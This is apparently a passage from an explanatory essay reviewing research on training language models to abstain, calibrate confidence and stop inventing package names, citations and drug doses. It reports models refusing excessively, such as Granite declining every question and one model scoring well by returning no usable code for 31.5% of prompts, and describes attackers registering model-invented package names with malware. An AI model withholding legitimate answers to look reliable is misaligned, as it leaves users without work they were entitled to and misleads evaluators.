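Most reinforcement training gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same low reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns more on average than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the results without retrieval.

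| Question set | Wrong answers before training (%) | After (%) | Right answers before training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 44.5 | 16.3 | 40.1 | 38.7 |
| NaturalQuestions | 49.2 | 30.9 | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| HotpotQA | 53.9 | 18.9 | 34.0 | 33.2 |
| MuSiQue | 64.7 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Wrong answers fell steeply on all four sets, while right answers hardly fell. The drop in right answers looks larger when compared with a version of the model that lost a point for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer. That version averaged 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong, while the one that could abstain without penalty averaged 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong. Removing the penalty for abstaining therefore led to about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

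All four sets contain short factual questions, so this is transfer between similar tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, but the share of problems the model declined to answer rose by only two points, to 2.7%. The training did no harm in maths, but this result is weak evidence that the habit of abstaining carried over.

### Letting the user set the threshold

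A pharmacist may want an answer only if the model is 90% sure, while a programmer who can test the code may accept 50%. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating such a threshold in the question, but in an earlier attempt to train a model to follow one, the model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to a step in a common training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right and six are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, the right answers score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The researchers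 removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on maths and HotpotQA, then tested on eight sets of questions. As the threshold for answering rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model now responded to the threshold, although its accuracy at the 90% threshold was still below 90%.

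The training helped much less with obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter version fell short of the requested accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average, almost the same as a model trained with ordinary rewards (37.2). It scored much better than that model on the overall measure, which penalises wrong answers, so it must have declined many more questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. Evidently, a model can become more willing to decline questions on a new subject without getting better at choosing which ones to decline.

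The tests also included AA-Omniscience, which has questions on health and software engineering. The average shortfall on it was 20.9 points, compared with 26.5 under ordinary rewards. He and colleagues give only one figure for the whole set, so we can't tell whether the model improved on both subjects. Breaking down these results by subject would be an easy first test of transfer.

### Training a model to state its confidence

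Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A model that says it is 70% sure gets 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. Claiming certainty would earn 1 for a right answer but −1 for a wrong one.

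The benefit of training on HotpotQA carried over to other question sets, though much of it was lost. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points on new HotpotQA questions, and averaged 21 points on six other sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. That was still much smaller than the base model's 40 points and the 46 points of a model trained only to be right.

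*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained only on maths became much better calibrated on SimpleQA, although it knew very few of the answers. The paper calls calibration a transferable "meta-skill". However, *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reports that abstention learned on questions about dates and time was hard to extend to other subjects.

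Even within one subject, such training can fail. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training a 14-billion-parameter model on trivia questions with a reward like Damani's. In the longest run, the model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned the method only lightly, so a better setup might have worked.

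### Abstention in medicine and code

There is some evidence that training models to say "I don't know" works in medicine, but none that the effect carries over to other areas. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on MedMCQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical exam questions. When "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, Qwen-3-4B chose it 41.0% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

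The method had a large drawback, because the model must have answered only the remaining 48.7% of questions correctly, compared with up to 67.5% before. If it had answered every question before, it had been right on nearly half of those it now declined. With the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B declined every question. The method also failed on a set of open-ended questions, because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. A request for a dose is open-ended, so this failure matters more for the meropenem example than the success on multiple choice.

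The right amount of abstention can also be hard to set through training data. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for answers, a model trained with 10% unanswerable questions refused 6.0% of questions and lost no accuracy. With 20%, the model refused 29.3% of questions, and the share it got right fell from 47.2% to 42.5%.

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) proposes a rule for when a model should decline a programming task. The rule worked about as well on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, after its designers had calibrated it on a similar set called MBPP. Both sets are code, so this result doesn't show whether the rule carries over to citations or medical facts. Declining a whole task also loses an otherwise correct program when the only error is one invented function.

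Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. In Churilov's tests, 5.0% of the package names GPT-5.4-mini mentioned were invented, the highest share of any model. Yet it had the lowest share of responses containing an invented name (2.2%), mainly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

### Retraining a model on package names

Spracklen's 2024 study of package names also tried several fixes on two models. One was a self-check, in which the model labeled each package it had named as valid or invalid. If it labeled a package invalid, it tried again without that package, up to five times. For fine-tuning, the team removed the invented names from earlier answers and trained the models on the 560,000 valid ones that remained.

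| Fix | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B (% of packages invented) | CodeLlama 7B (% of packages invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Self-check | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Retrieval | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 10.3 |

The self-check did little for CodeLlama, which classified most packages as valid. Fine-tuning worked best, but it made the models worse at programming. The share of HumanEval problems solved on the first try fell from 51.4% to 25.3% for DeepSeek and from 19.6% to 16.4% for CodeLlama.

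*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that avoids most of this damage. The model answers coding prompts, and a program looks up each package in a copy of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Training then makes the tokens in real names more likely and the tokens in invented names less likely, while keeping all other tokens close to what the model would have written before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process repeats.

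Training cut the share of invented packages from 21.2% to 2.6% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while the model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a 16-billion-parameter model, invented packages fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. The test prompts were rewordings of the 20 prompts used to start training, so the method may do less well on unrelated tasks. Without the rewording step, the rate of invented packages on new prompts was 12.7%, compared with 3.9% after six rounds of rewording. A fix that has trouble carrying over to differently worded coding requests is unlikely to reduce wrong drug doses on its own.

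In one example, involving a web framework that supports the WSGI and ASGI standards, the model initially favoured the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi`. Training pushed their probability towards zero and raised that of the real packages `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` from near zero to near certainty. The model seems to have learned better names for this kind of request, rather than a general habit of checking whether something exists.

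Spracklen and colleagues didn't test whether the model also invented fewer papers or gave better medical answers after the training. A lack of improvement there would be weak evidence about causes, because they designed the method to change only package names. They also exclude errors spread across a clause, which would leave out much wrong medical advice, because a sentence about a drug may be false through how its words combine and not through a single invented name that training could suppress, as it can in code.

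### Methods for factual text applied to packages

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* comes closer to testing whether fixes carry over between areas. It took other researchers' methods for making ordinary text more factual and applied them to package recommendations from eight small models in four programming languages.

The DoLa method compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers and favours tokens that become more likely in the late ones, on the theory that later layers hold more factual knowledge. Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison between a larger and a smaller model. Nudging uses tokens from a second model when the first model's confidence is low. The table averages the published rates across the four languages and lists the two DeepSeek models separately, since the methods affected them very differently.

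| Method | Six other models (% of packages invented) | Two DeepSeek models (% of packages invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.3 | 30.9 |
| Always the most probable token | 21.7 | 37.3 |
| DoLa | 23.1 | 82.6 |
| Contrastive decoding | 23.7 | 48.0 |
| Nudging | 17.1 | 54.9 |

There is no clear sign that DoLa's comparison of layers helped with invented packages. If it had, that might have pointed to a shared internal cause. With DoLa, the average rate of invented packages across the four languages fell for five of the eight models, but not for the DeepSeek models or for Gemma-4B, which invented more packages in every language. But always picking the most probable token, with no adjustment for factuality, worked slightly better than DoLa when averaged over the six models outside the DeepSeek family. Nudging did beat this simple method on those six models, though perhaps because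 its second model had learned more packages.

The DeepSeek results don't show that invented packages have a different cause either. The researchers used the same settings for all the models, and better settings might have avoided the damage. A method that fails in a new area may only need adjusting.

### What a program can check

Checking the output depends on having a reliable record to compare it with, whatever caused the error. The three areas differ more clearly in whether such a record exists than in anything inside the model.

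Invented function and argument names are the easiest to check. Both `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` and `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` raise an error when run, because the function in the first and the argument in the second don't exist. Python raises the error only when it reaches that line, so a test has to run every part of the program.

A program can look up a package name in the public index to check whether it exists. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two different queries both found nothing, and did so again at least 12 hours later. But someone can register an absent name later. Suppose a model tells a programmer to install a JavaScript package that doesn't exist, and the check blocks the installation. If an attacker then publishes malware under that name, the same check will find a package and allow the installation the next time a model invents the name.

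Someone registered at least one name in Churilov's data with malware after the models had invented it, and npm, the index for JavaScript packages, later removed it. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, mostly for unknown purposes. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can collect the names that popular models invent most often and register them in advance. A safer check would also look at the package's age and at records of known malware, or accept only packages from an approved list.

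Searching a bibliographic database can nearly settle whether a paper exists. When Zhao and colleagues searched two large databases for the titles in their 111 million references, about 5% had no match. Excluding websites and other non-academic sources, and repairing badly extracted titles, reduced this to about 1.5%, and a Google Scholar search then found some of the rest. Most of the initial mismatches were therefore false alarms. Journals seem to miss many non-existent references, since about 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints were still in the published versions.

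This check can't catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain. In HalluHard's example, a model cites SimpleQA as a test of time-sensitive knowledge. That citation would pass because the title matches a real paper. Finding the error requires reading how SimpleQA's questions were chosen. A second language model can do this reading, as HalluHard's judge does, but less reliably than it can check whether a source exists.

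A registry can't be used to check whether a dose suits a patient. A program could redo the arithmetic in Claude's meropenem answer for the toddler and flag the tenfold error in the hourly figure. If the model then corrected that figure, the answer would pass the check, but the daily dose would still be at most half what the specialists recommended. A table of standard doses could catch errors for typical patients, but this child's dose depends on weight, infection and type of dialysis.

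### What a developer can expect

Each account of the cause implies something different for a developer who has reduced one kind of fabrication.

| If the failures share | What should happen | Tested across the three areas? |
|---|---|---|
| One internal cause | A change inside the model that stops invented functions also reduces invented papers and wrong doses | No |
| The pressure to answer, but not the way recall fails | Abstention training carries over, but detectors need refitting for each area | No; abstention training has carried over between general-knowledge sets |
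| Gaps in the training text | Supplying the missing facts helps everywhere, but each area needs its own source | Partly; sources helped with code and references, but nobody has tested doses in the same way |
| No cause | Each area needs its own fix | No; researchers tested the package fixes only on packages |

The second row is the most practical to test. Researchers could reward a model for abstaining on programming questions alone, then ask it for references and doses. They would need to train a second copy on the same questions without rewarding abstention, to separate the effect of the reward from that of extra practice. They would also have to count each copy's right answers, because otherwise a model that declined everything, as Granite did, would look like a complete success.

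Until someone runs that test, a hospital can't rely on a model's record in code or trivia. The SimpleQA results suggest that a model may decline more questions on an unfamiliar subject while the answers it does give remain as unreliable as before. The hospital would have to measure how often the model declines and how often its answers are wrong, using the hospital's own drug questions and answers that specialists had already agreed on.
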